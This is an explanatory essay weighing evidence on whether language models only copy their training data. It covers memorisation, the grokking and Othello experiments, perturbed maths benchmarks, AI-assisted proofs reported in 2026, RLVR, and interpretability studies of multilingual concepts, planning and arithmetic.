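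By any of these estimates, a model is too small to store a full copy of its training data. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens. At 3.6 bits per weight, it would have about 0.002 bits for each token. But even at the lowest estimate, a model with 70 billion weights could hold at least 25,000 texts as long as *The Great Gatsby* without compression, if it stored nothing else. A model can therefore recite *Harry Potter* even though it has stored almost none of its other training text word for word.

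Morris and colleagues then switched from random strings to real text, after removing duplicates. The models memorised individual passages until their capacity was full, and only then began to get better at predicting text they had not seen. With enough training data, they could complete training passages no more often than unseen ones, so their successful completions came from general knowledge of how text continues rather than memory of the passage. Famous books are an exception, probably because copies and quotations of them appear all over the web.

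One explanation for the switch is that a model without room for every example has to store what the examples have in common. That could be a rule or a large collection of shallow regularities, and researchers have to examine the model's internal workings to tell which.

### A network that learned to add

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a single-layer network to add numbers modulo 113. Modular addition works like a clock, where the count starts again after the highest number. Modulo 7, for example, the numbers run from 0 to 6, so 5 + 4 is 2. With 113 numbers there are 12,769 pairs, and the network trained on 30% of them.

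The model soon got all the training pairs right and nearly all the others wrong, as it would if it had only memorised the training pairs. With further training, its accuracy on the other 70% of pairs rose to nearly 100% after around 10,000 passes through the data. Researchers call such a late jump "grokking".

Nanda and colleagues worked out from the weights how the network did it. It places the numbers around a circle, so that each number a becomes an angle, 2πka/p, where p is the size of the clock and k sets how many times the numbers go round the circle. The network stores the cosine and sine of that angle. To add two numbers it has to add their angles, which it does with a formula from school trigonometry:

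cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

A matching formula gives the sine. The network then gives every possible answer c a score:

score(c) = cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

A cosine reaches its maximum, 1, when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns. That happens when c equals a + b on the clock. These are the scores for 5 + 4 on the seven-hour clock:

| Answer c | Score with k = 1 | Score with k = 2 | Total |
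|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| **2** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **2.00** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

With k = 1 alone, the right answer leads its neighbours by only 0.38. The second wave also peaks at the right answer but gives the other answers different scores, so adding it raises the lead to 1.60. Additional waves matter more on a large clock. With 113 numbers and k = 1 alone, the right answer would score 1 and its neighbours 0.998. The network used five values of k: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and its neighbours about −2.

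The formula accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. Nanda and colleagues also found more convincing evidence that the five waves produce the answers. When they removed the waves from the network's calculations, its accuracy fell to chance. When they removed all the other frequencies instead, the network did slightly better than before.

The network had built this method gradually while it was still relying on memorised answers, and its accuracy jumped late in training as those answers faded. It had enough capacity to store them, so limited capacity can't be the only reason networks learn rules. Here the pressure came from weight decay, which constantly shrinks the weights during training and so favours solutions that work with small weights. Without weight decay or a similar pressure, the jump did not happen.

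*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that a network trained with other settings may learn a different method. But this network calculated about 9,000 sums that were not among its training examples, and one clear case is enough to refute the claim that neural networks can only store and rearrange their examples.

This result is weaker evidence against the view that models only interpolate. The network had seen each number in dozens of other sums, so the new pairs fell among familiar ones, and it had no way to represent a number above 112. A network that only does clock addition is also very different from a chatbot.

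Othello-GPT is a step closer to language, because it learned from sequences of symbols written for another purpose. In *Emergent World Representations*, Kenneth Li and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind ChatGPT, to predict the next move in written records of the board game Othello, without giving it the board or the rules. The researchers could still read the position of the pieces from the network's activations. When they altered the activations to describe a different position, the network predicted moves that would be legal there. This meets both of Millière and Buckner's conditions for a representation, at least in a domain as small as a board game.

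### Problems with small changes

Researchers can rarely take a large language model apart like this, so they change a familiar problem slightly and see whether the model still gets the answer right. The best-known test of this kind is *GSM-Symbolic*, by Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple (2024). In one of its problems, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice as many on Sunday as on Friday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". Size doesn't affect the count, so the answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

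Adding an irrelevant clause, like the one about small kiwis, lowered the accuracy of Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, by 65%. Stronger models, including OpenAI's o1-preview, also did significantly worse. Mirzadeh and colleagues suspect that the models had learned from problems in which every number matters, and so turned every number into an operation. People often cite the 65% drop, sometimes as if changing the names in a problem had caused it, but changing only the names had a much milder effect.

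The kiwi mistake looks like pattern matching, but it could also come from assuming that the small kiwis must affect the answer, since school problems normally contain only relevant facts. To test this, Mirzadeh and colleagues showed models eight worked versions of the same question without the extra clause, then asked the version that included it. Several models still failed, though some of the weaker ones improved a lot.

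The other half of the study has held up less well. Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 school problems into templates, filled each with new names and numbers in 50 ways, and found that 25 models generally did worse on the new versions. They took this as a sign that models copy reasoning steps from their training data. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) repeated the test on 20 of the models, using statistics that account for differences in problem difficulty, and found a statistically significant change in only eight.

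Długosz and colleagues also found that the new versions contained larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had reported no significant increase. After adjusting for the larger numbers, the drop in performance was no longer significant in four of the eight models. One model, phi-2, stopped doing worse on the new versions when it could write a short program to do the arithmetic, which suggests that it could set up the problem but not do the sums. They concluded that only two models seemed to rely purely on learned patterns.

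A drop that fails a significance test may still be real, especially with only 100 original problems. The recheck did not include the problems with irrelevant clauses, so it does not change the kiwi result. It does undermine the broad conclusion that language models as a group cannot reason.

### Combining known steps

Critics also argue that models fail when they have to combine familiar steps in a new way. *Faith and Fate* (2023) makes this case with tasks such as long multiplication. According to Mirzadeh and colleagues, it found that the complete chain of calculation steps appeared in the training data much more often for problems the models got right than for problems they got wrong. This is what we would expect if a model recalls whole chains instead of carrying out each step.

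*Faith and Fate* also contains a proof that errors build up. If a model multiplies a number by one digit at a time and gets each step wrong 1% of the time, the chance that every step is right is 0.99ⁿ for n digits, which is about 90% for ten digits and 37% for a hundred. Under the proof's assumptions, the chance of a wrong final answer approaches certainty as n grows. The same is true of a person who makes occasional slips and never checks their work. The proof shows that long calculations need checking or very low error rates, but it doesn't show whether a model is following a rule.

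In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on strings of letters so that they could control the training data completely. The models learned two operations. One replaces each letter with the letter 13 places along the alphabet, so that APPLE becomes NCCYR, and the other moves the first letter to the end, which gives PPLEA. Each problem required two operations in a row, with the intermediate string written out as a chain of thought.

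When Zhao and colleagues tested models on combinations of operations from the training data, the models were right 100% of the time. The researchers then trained models on three of the four possible combinations and tested them on the fourth, which was the letter-moving operation twice. Accuracy fell to 0.01%. The models had practised both operations and wrote the correct intermediate string every time, but they then got the final string wrong.

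In another test, models that had learned to shift the alphabet and move a letter in one order had to do the two steps in the reverse order. They got the right final answer every time, but their intermediate strings were always wrong. The order doesn't affect the result, so the models could repeat the old routine and still be right. A correct answer therefore doesn't guarantee that the model followed the steps in the question.

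This is strong evidence for the interpolation reading, but only for models with very little experience. A network trained on three combinations gets little evidence that operations combine freely, whereas the adding network was trained on thousands of sums that all followed one rule. Zhao and colleagues found that the models quickly learned the new combination when it made up just 0.015% of the data in further training. The models seem to have had most of what they needed, but lacked examples showing that the operations could be combined that way. A chatbot's training data contains far more kinds of combination, though nobody can list which ones it leaves out.

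Most of these results now describe old or small models. Długosz and colleagues tested only models from the 2024 study, all with fewer than 30 billion weights. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) covers seven newer models, with 14 to 120 billion weights, that write long chains of thought. A program generates logic puzzles for them. Each puzzle is a list of conditions, and the model must decide whether all the conditions can be true together. The program can add conditions that don't affect the answer, much like the small kiwis, and it words every puzzle in six ways.

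Accuracy alone was a poor measure even here, because a model can score well by answering "yes" too often, so the researchers also asked for a solution that a program could check. One of the models, Phi4-reasoning-plus, often ran past the length limit without giving a usable answer. That is a failure, but it doesn't clearly show that the model misunderstood the rule. Anyone can download all seven models, which are smaller than the leading commercial systems. The new theorems in the next section are a harder test for those commercial systems than school problems about fruit.

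### Which versions of the claim survive?

Models do not, in general, just copy their training data. They don't have room to store it all, most of their longer word sequences are new, and at least one network has been shown to calculate answers it never saw. But models do copy some famous books and much-repeated passages. They therefore keep more than general statistics about language, which would not be enough for a model to recite *Harry Potter*.

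The interpolation reading works as a description of when models become unreliable, but not as a law about what they can do, because networks can learn rules that cover new cases. It fits the results on Zhao and colleagues' letter strings very well and those on the kiwi problem fairly well. These experiments did not include the leading models of 2026, so how far it fits them is still open.

This evidence does little to weaken the form-only reading, since a critic can accept that a network adds correctly and still deny that the numbers mean anything to it. Othello-GPT is a stronger challenge to critics who would accept an internal model of a situation as a kind of meaning, but the only situation it models is the game.

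The adding network poses a small but interesting challenge to the ceiling reading, the view that models cannot go beyond the concepts in their data. Its training data contained only whole numbers and their sums, yet it ended up using sines, cosines and rotation. A defender of the ceiling reading can reply that the circular pattern was already in the sums, and that mathematicians described it long ago. The method is therefore not new to us, but the network had no access to the mathematicians' writing.

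## Do new mathematical results show that models go beyond their data?

When a model proves a theorem that had been open for decades, the claim that it only copies is false for that theorem, unless its training data contained an overlooked solution. The other versions of the recombination claim could still be true, because a new proof may be an arrangement of old ideas. To test them, we have to examine which parts of the method already existed, what the model added and how much help it had.

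The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden distinguished three kinds of creativity in *The Creative Mind* (1990). Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in new ways, as a poetic image does. Exploratory creativity finds something new within fixed rules, such as a strong chess opening that nobody had played. Transformational creativity changes the rules, so that people can have ideas that were impossible before. Mathematicians did this to geometry when they dropped Euclid's assumption about parallel lines. The ceiling reading, on which models cannot go beyond the concepts in their data, rules out only transformational creativity.

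### Points exactly one unit apart

Suppose you place n points on a flat sheet and want as many pairs as possible to be exactly one unit apart. In a square grid with a spacing of 1, each point far enough from the edge has four others at distance 1 and twelve at distance 5. Four of those twelve lie along the grid lines, and you reach the other eight by going 3 one way and 4 the other. If you shrink the grid to a fifth of its size, all twelve are one unit away. In 1946, Paul Erdős used this method with larger, carefully chosen distances. The number of pairs then grows slightly faster than n, but more slowly than n^(1+ε) for any fixed ε above zero. Erdős conjectured that this upper limit holds for every arrangement.

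In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model proved the conjecture false. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, give a simplified proof, followed by comments from each of the nine mathematicians. Their proof has an ε of about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, which is very small but enough to disprove the conjecture. Senger (2026), in *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem*, reports that Will Sawin, one of the nine, then raised ε to 0.014114.

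The construction starts from Erdős's grid, where each point can stand for a number a + bi, with a and b whole numbers and i the square root of −1. These numbers are the integers of one number system, and there are infinitely many larger systems with integers of their own. The integers of a larger system form a lattice, a regular pattern of points, in a space with many coordinates, where each coordinate is a position on a plane. If a step between two lattice points moves every coordinate by exactly one unit, then keeping only one coordinate gives two points on a plane that are still one unit apart.

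The model found systems with many such steps. With f coordinates, the sheet has at most Cᶠ points, and each point has on average at least cᶠ neighbours at distance 1, where c and C are fixed numbers above 1. The average number of neighbours is therefore at least a fixed positive power of the number of points, which Erdős thought impossible.

The model produced the mathematics in one go, and people then improved the presentation with Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. Most of the parts were old. Number theorists already knew how to build the sequence of number systems, and they had used a similar counting argument for another purpose. The new step was to let the systems grow without limit. Erdős kept one system and brought in more and more primes, whereas the model's proof keeps the primes fixed and enlarges the system. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a version of the proof in Lean, a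 language in which a computer checks every step. That version assumes two earlier results about the number systems and proves the rest in 14,831 lines.

The commentators disagree about how big a step that was. Sawin shows that it was easy to miss because any single larger system gives exactly Erdős's result, so nothing suggests that a sequence of them would do better. Jacob Tsimerman had tried to build a counterexample from systems of limited size and found the idea of growing ones "very scary". Arul Shankar concludes that models can have original and ingenious ideas. Melanie Matchett Wood thinks the same experts would have found the counterexample if somebody had brought them together to look for it, though nobody had a reason to. Thomas Bloom credits the model with unusual patience and a very wide knowledge of existing techniques, and notes that its proof adds no powerful new geometric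 tools.

Timothy Gowers suggests measuring the step by the length of the shortest string of ones and zeros that would give experts enough hints to reconstruct the proof. A ten-digit string adds little, since an expert could try all 1,024 possibilities, but there are about a trillion forty-digit strings, too many to try. Here the hints might be to look for a counterexample, to generalise the grid, and to use growing number systems while keeping the primes small. Gowers guesses that the full list is fairly short, and shorter than the one for the proof that Larry Guth and Nets Katz found without AI for a closely related problem.

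Gowers admits this is a hunch, but the measure is more useful than asking whether a proof "only" recombines. On Boden's scale, the disproof looks like combination and exploration, at a level many excellent mathematicians had failed to reach.

### A map with three inputs and one output

The Jacobian conjecture, from 1939, concerns formulas that turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length by adding and multiplying. Suppose that such a formula never gives the same output for two inputs that are very close together. The conjecture says that it then never gives the same output for any two inputs. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample found with the company's model Claude Fable 5. It takes three numbers, x, y and z, and returns these three:

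(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

2x − 3x²y − x³z

The inputs (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all give (−1/4, 0, 0), as anyone can check by hand. Confirming that nearby inputs never give the same output takes a little calculus.

Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, checked the result independently by computer. They report that the announcement credits the mathematician Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude Fable with work leading to the formula, which doesn't settle who had the decisive idea. The answer was probably not in the training data. *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (2026) recounts that Claude, asked about the conjecture a couple of days after the discovery, replied that it was still open. (A model can also fail to recall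 something it was trained on, so this is only mild evidence.)

Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, thinks it highly unlikely that a computer could have found the formula by trying possibilities. For a formula of this size, the condition on nearby inputs amounts to 1,329 equations that must all hold at once, but there are only 360 coefficients to adjust, 120 in each of the formula's three polynomials.

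Mathematicians have since found a more natural way to see it, which starts from school algebra. The cubic (t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3) is a linear expression times a quadratic one in three different ways:

(t − 1)(t² − 5t + 6) = (t − 2)(t² − 4t + 3) = (t − 3)(t² − 3t + 2)

So if the input is the pair of factors and the output is their product, three inputs give the same output. Yet a small change to one pair cannot turn it into another of the three, because the root of its linear factor moves only slightly and stays away from the other two roots. The map therefore has two properties that could not occur together if the conjecture were true. The hard part is showing that a suitable three-dimensional slice of these pairs is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao proves this by calculation but has no completely satisfying geometric explanation for it.

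Polynomials form a space with fixed rules, so finding the formula is exploratory creativity. The explanation of the formula uses very old ideas, but people worked it out afterwards, so it isn't evidence of how the model found the formula. The model may have combined these ideas or found the formula another way.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives a plain version that treats each whole number x as if it were prime with probability 1/ln(x), where ln is the natural logarithm. The hypothesis is that the actual number of primes up to n stays close to the number expected from these probabilities, with an error never much larger than √n. Up to a million, the expected number is about 78,627 and the actual number is 78,498,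 so the error is 129, while √n is 1,000.

On 20 November 2026, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that was made with Claude. It is about 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean community certified it the next day. This time a person contributed a lot. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises reporting that Alpöge guided the work for months. *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (Marcus, 2026) argues that current AI could not have done it alone. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Alpöge as writing that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Marcus and Alpöge could both be right, since choosing a promising route and completing it are different skills.

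The proof builds on an argument that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969 for a simpler, related hypothesis. To show that certain equations have few solutions, Stepanov built a polynomial that equals zero many times over at every solution, just as (t − 2)³ is zero three times over at t = 2. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeats, so if it is zero ten times over at every solution, there are at most ten solutions.

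Repeated zeros are hard to imitate in work on whole numbers, because detecting them takes something like calculus, and whole numbers cannot be differentiated. The new proof instead uses a chain of operations called theta lifts, each of which takes the place of one repetition. Alpöge steered the project to the setting where this could work, and Claude proposed the length of the chain.

If this replacement is as new as it looks, it is the best candidate of the three for transformational creativity, but mathematicians can't yet say whether it is. Filippo Nuccio, a number theorist whom Torres cites, says that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years, so many of its parts are known. McBurnett quotes Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". People can check the proof but cannot yet read it. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof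 of the Riemann hypothesis*, compares it to Move 37, the startling move that AlphaGo made against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. That comparison may understate the proof's originality, since AlphaGo was exploring a game whose rules people had fixed.

The Riemann proof also helps answer a worry about selection, that models may solve only the few famous problems that happen to yield to known techniques. Wood points out that the published disproof of Erdős's conjecture doesn't show how often models have claimed proofs and been wrong. Daniel Litt, another of the nine commentators, adds that the best autonomous AI mathematics has come from running models through whole lists of problems. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), replies that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance, more often than any other problem, as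 the sign to watch for. That is a good answer to the worry about selection, although the Riemann proof is also the case with the most human guidance.

### Would human proofs pass the same test?

Most human proofs would fail a test that allowed no familiar parts. Erdős's grid relies on facts about sums of two squares that mathematicians had known for centuries. Litt lists other well-known problems that people solved with a short, clever argument, and says the new disproof is similar. If this counts as thinking when a mathematician does it, a critic needs some other reason not to call it thinking when a model does it.

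One reason might be that we can't tell what a model worked out for itself. The model's paper on unit distances didn't cite closely related earlier ideas. Wood notes that if a human author did this, colleagues would assume the author hadn't known the earlier work and had found the ideas independently. But a model has, in some sense, been trained on all of it. Victor Wang, another commentator, thinks the model's chain of thought probably shows it using particular earlier papers. It's therefore hard to credit a model with rediscovering anything, and we can safely credit it only with what no one had done before.

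A more serious difference is that people also built the theories these proofs draw on. In Litt's field, well-known problems usually need new theory rather than a clever argument, and as of May 2026 AI had made very little difference there. Gowers expects models to become good at building theories and framing definitions soon. Transformation would be easiest to recognise in that kind of work.

One recent proof hints that models can go beyond their data. In October 2026 OpenAI released more than 370 mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to some problems. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards proving the conjecture for many years, as saying that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", meaning a scheme for writing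 information with built-in redundancy. This was a first impression of a paper that Moshkovitz found almost unreadable. Someone who thinks models cannot go beyond their data could also call the code a variation on an old concept, though the same could be said of most human concepts.

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede set a different standard by requiring a proof to give people insight. They grant that human proofs are often full of gaps and small mistakes. A proof could fail their standard and still be highly original, because the standard concerns what readers gain from the proof.

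### Does RLVR add abilities?

Some critics think training limits how far models can go beyond their data. RLVR can reward only answers that the model already produces, so it may only make a pretrained model more likely to do what it could do before.

Researchers test this with a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then:

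pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Take two invented problems. Before RLVR, the model solves the easier one in 20% of attempts and the harder one in 2%. Afterwards it solves the easier one in 80% and the harder one never. These are the averages over both problems:

| Attempts at each problem (k) | Before RLVR | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 40% |
| 10 | 54% | 50% |
| 200 | 99% | 50% |

The trained model scores far better with one attempt, but with 200 attempts it still solves only half the problems, while the model from before RLVR, called the base model, solves almost all of them. Yue and colleagues (2025) found a milder form of this pattern in real models. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) summarises their finding that standard RLVR often raises pass@1 but fails to raise pass@k for large k, and sometimes lowers it. The usual explanation is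 that the model gets no reward to learn from on problems it never solves.

*ProRL* (2025), from the chip company Nvidia, reached the opposite conclusion using a small model trained for much longer and on a wider range of tasks. It reports that the trained model could solve some problems that the base model failed no matter how many attempts it had.

Work from 2026 suggests that the two results are compatible. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RLVR improves small steps the model can already do, which makes possible long solutions that were absent from the base model. The arithmetic makes this plausible. If a solution takes twenty steps and the model gets each right half the time, it succeeds about once in a million attempts. If training raises each step to 95%, it succeeds 36% of the time. Training has only made each step more reliable, but to a user the ability to solve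 the problem is new. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* likewise argues that training can raise the limit if it arranges problems so that the model can learn from them at each stage.

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026) directly compares the rival explanations by intervening on the base model of one RLVR-trained model as it works on hard competition problems. It traces the improvement to a few decisions that the base model would not make. If that holds for other models, most of a solution comes from abilities the model had before RLVR, and the training adds the choices needed to succeed.

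Pass@k can also overstate the base model's ability. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, 1,000 random guesses will include it at least once 63% of the time. Since a language model normally gives every possible text some tiny probability, it would eventually write any proof if given unlimited attempts. The claim that RLVR only brings out existing abilities is therefore meaningful only for a stated number of attempts, and it is better tested by checking the reasoning as well as the answer.

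Even if Yue and colleagues are right about RLVR in general, their result doesn't show whether either model goes beyond its training data, because they compared the trained model only with its base model. The adding network in the previous section learned a rule that covered thousands of sums it had never seen, without any reward training. If pretraining gives a large model rules of that kind, the model could write a proof that nobody had written before, even if RLVR only selects among abilities it already has.

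## Does a model's reasoning happen in its words or beneath them?

You can't tell from a finished proof how a model found it. You can look at the model's chain of thought and its activations, but they don't always show the same reasoning.

If most of a model's reasoning takes place in the words it writes, people can follow it by reading them. Such a model would start making mistakes if its language drifted too far, whereas a model that reasons mostly in its activations could change its wording a great deal and still answer correctly. Researchers have looked for content in the activations that isn't specific to any one language, and they have tested how much a model's answers depend on the text it writes.

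### Do models think in English?

Meta's open Llama 2 models, released in 2023, learned from text that was 89.7% English and 0.13% Chinese, yet they can translate French into Chinese. A popular explanation is that such models translate everything into English, think in English and translate the answer back. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Do Llamas Work in English?* by reading the activations in the models' intermediate layers.

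Their method, the logit lens, computes next-token probabilities from the activations after a middle layer instead of the last one, to show what the model would predict if it stopped there. One prompt gave Llama 2 four French words with their Chinese translations, and then "fleur" (flower) by itself. After the last layer, the most likely token was the Chinese 花, but in the middle layers it was the English "flower". The pattern was much the same in all three sizes of the model. The first half of the layers gave no sensible word, then the probability of the English word rose, and the Chinese word overtook it near the end.

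The logit lens can only output tokens from the model's vocabulary, so what looks like translation through English may have another explanation. If the activations represented the idea of a flower, and that idea lay closer to the English word than to the Chinese one, the lens would still print "flower". Wendler and colleagues prefer this explanation. They conclude from the geometry of the activations that the middle layers work in a space of concepts that is biased towards English.

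### Moving a concept from one prompt to another

Researchers often train a probe, a small program that picks out a fact from a model's activations, such as which language a text is in. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) points out that a successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. Changing that information may therefore have no effect on the model's output.

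Researchers test whether activations cause an output by changing them and seeing whether the output changes. In activation patching, they run the model on two prompts, copy some activations from the first run into the second, and let the second run continue. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, did this with Llama 2. They prompted the model to translate the German word for "book" into Italian in the first run, and the French word for "lemon" into Chinese in the second. They then copied the last token's activations from the first run into the second, one layer at a time.

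| Layer copied | Most likely output of the second run | What the copy changed |
|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | "Lemon" in Chinese | Nothing |
| 12–16 | "Lemon" in Italian ("limone") | The language |
| 17–31 | "Book" in Italian ("libro") | The language and the concept |

"Limone" was not the correct answer to either prompt. It appeared because the model determines the output language a few layers before the concept, so a copy from those layers replaces the language but not the concept.

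Dumas and colleagues then tested whether a model's concepts are tied to particular languages. They averaged the activations for a concept over prompts in several languages and patched the average into the model. If the model kept a separate version of "book" for each language, the average should have been a useless blend. Instead, the model translated better with it and could also write a definition from it. Other models, from several companies, gave similar results. But the tests used simple words such as "book" and "lemon", which nearly every language has, so they reveal less about concepts that languages divide up differently.

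A patch can also change the output without transferring any content, so researchers need a comparison. In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) used sentences that Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, translated well from one language and badly from another. For example, the model might have translated the Hindi version into good English and the Kashmiri version into poor English. They copied activations from the good run into the bad run. For comparison, they also copied in activations from a good run on an unrelated sentence.

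At layer 17 of 34, a copy from the matching sentence raised the score by 1.79 points on a 100-point scale of overlap with a human translation, while a copy from the unrelated sentence lowered it by 2.35. Both runs had the same target language, so the difference must come from the content. When the bad run's target was a language other than English, a copy from layer 15 or 16 of a run into English switched its output to English, and an unrelated sentence worked just as well. The specific non-English language was determined only at about layer 24. English again looks like a default that the model has to override.

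Qian and Scherrer also report a larger gain on multiple-choice questions about a passage. They chose questions that the model answered correctly in one language and wrongly in another. When they patched the successful run into the failed one, accuracy rose from 22% at layer 16 to 71% at layer 17. Patching in unrelated runs left accuracy near the 25% expected from guessing. But the right answer is the same letter in every language, so the patch may have carried little more than that letter. The small gain in translation is better evidence that content moves between languages.

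They also found an example of information that is present but has no effect. A few components in the later layers clearly distinguished between closely related target languages, yet changing the activations at the last token did not change which language the model wrote.

### What do the languages share?

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language*, looked for the parts of a model that do this common work. They studied 20 open models in six languages, including English, Thai and Swahili. They treated each row or column of weights as a neuron and identified the neurons that noticeably changed the model's result when set to zero. Some neurons mattered in all six languages, while others, which they call exclusive, mattered in some but not all. Each group made up roughly 0.3% of the model.

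To compare the two groups, they measured the rise in perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts text, after switching each group off:

importance = (rise per shared neuron) ÷ (rise per exclusive neuron)

In early models such as the first LLaMA, the two kinds of neuron mattered about equally. In the Qwen2.5 models of 2024, switching off the shared neurons often did several orders of magnitude more damage than switching off the other kind. Switching off the same number of random neurons did almost no damage. Within each series of models, the proportion of shared neurons also rose with ability in other languages. The average correlation was 0.92, although each series has only a few generations.

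Chen and colleagues take this as a sign of emerging abstract thought, but the experiment can't show that. A part that the model needs in every language might hold concepts, or it might do something more basic, such as keeping the numbers within a workable range. The experiment also included only models with at most 9 billion weights.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic researchers Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) identified some of the shared content in a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. A single neuron usually takes part in many unrelated jobs, so they trained a substitute network to imitate the model using 30 million "features", each of which tends to respond to one recognisable thing, such as Texas or words that rhyme with "it". They traced how the features affect one another, then checked the result by strengthening or suppressing the same features in the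 original model.

Researchers asked a model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features they had labelled as multilingual, 20 were active in all three prompts. Other features tracked the language. The researchers could change each part separately. When they replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym", taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in whichever language it was writing. Replacing "small" with "hot" produced the opposite of "hot", again in the right language. The synonym swap needed about six times the features' normal strength, so it shows only that the model can use these features this way, not that it does so at ordinary levels.

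The overlap also appeared when paragraphs on many other subjects were compared with their translations. The middle layers shared the most features across languages, while the first and last layers were much more tied to one language. Claude 3.5 Haiku had more overlap than a smaller model, especially between languages with different scripts. The shared features were still connected more directly to English words than to words in other languages.

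The idea that models think in English is partly right, but it is more accurate to say that they use concepts largely shared across languages, which they can express most easily in English. Millière and Buckner set two conditions for a representation: researchers can read it off, and altering it changes the output to match. Both conditions now hold for ordinary concepts in a commercial chatbot as well as for an Othello board. The shared concepts are hard to explain if the model only stitches together familiar strings of words, since the French and Chinese prompts have no words in common. A critic who holds that form alone carries no meaning can reply that languages describe the same world in similar patterns, and that the model has found the pattern they share.

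### A rhyme chosen before the line

Lindsey and colleagues also studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It might have written this line without planning a rhyme until it reached the last word.

Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit". In a random sample of 25 poems, they replaced the planned word with either "rabbit" or "green", and the model ended the line with the new word in 70% of cases. With "green", for example, it followed "The silver moon casts its gentle light" with "Upon the meadow's verdant green". In the carrot couplet, the same change had an effect only at the line break. The planned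 word also influenced the words before it, such as "like", which sets up a comparison with a rabbit.

The researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the model doesn't always plan or their method misses some of its plans. Still, the carrot couplet shows that a model can take later words into account even though it outputs one token at a time. Training a model to predict the next token may even encourage planning, because a model that has already selected a rhyme can better predict the words leading up to it.

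A model can also combine facts without writing out the intermediate step. To complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model activated features for Texas and then for Austin, although "Texas" appears nowhere in the text. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, it answered "Sacramento". The model also had a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so it was using an ordinary association alongside the two-step route.

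Lindsey and colleagues selected all these cases from their successes. Their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only a small part of what the model was doing.

### A sum done one way and explained another

When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, it works along two paths at once. One estimates that the answer is somewhere near 92. The other uses a memorised fact, that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together these give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5. But when Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

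They think the mismatch comes from two separate kinds of learning. The model learned to explain sums by imitating people's written explanations, but it learned to do sums through adjustments to its weights that nobody designed. Neither would necessarily have taught it how its own addition works.

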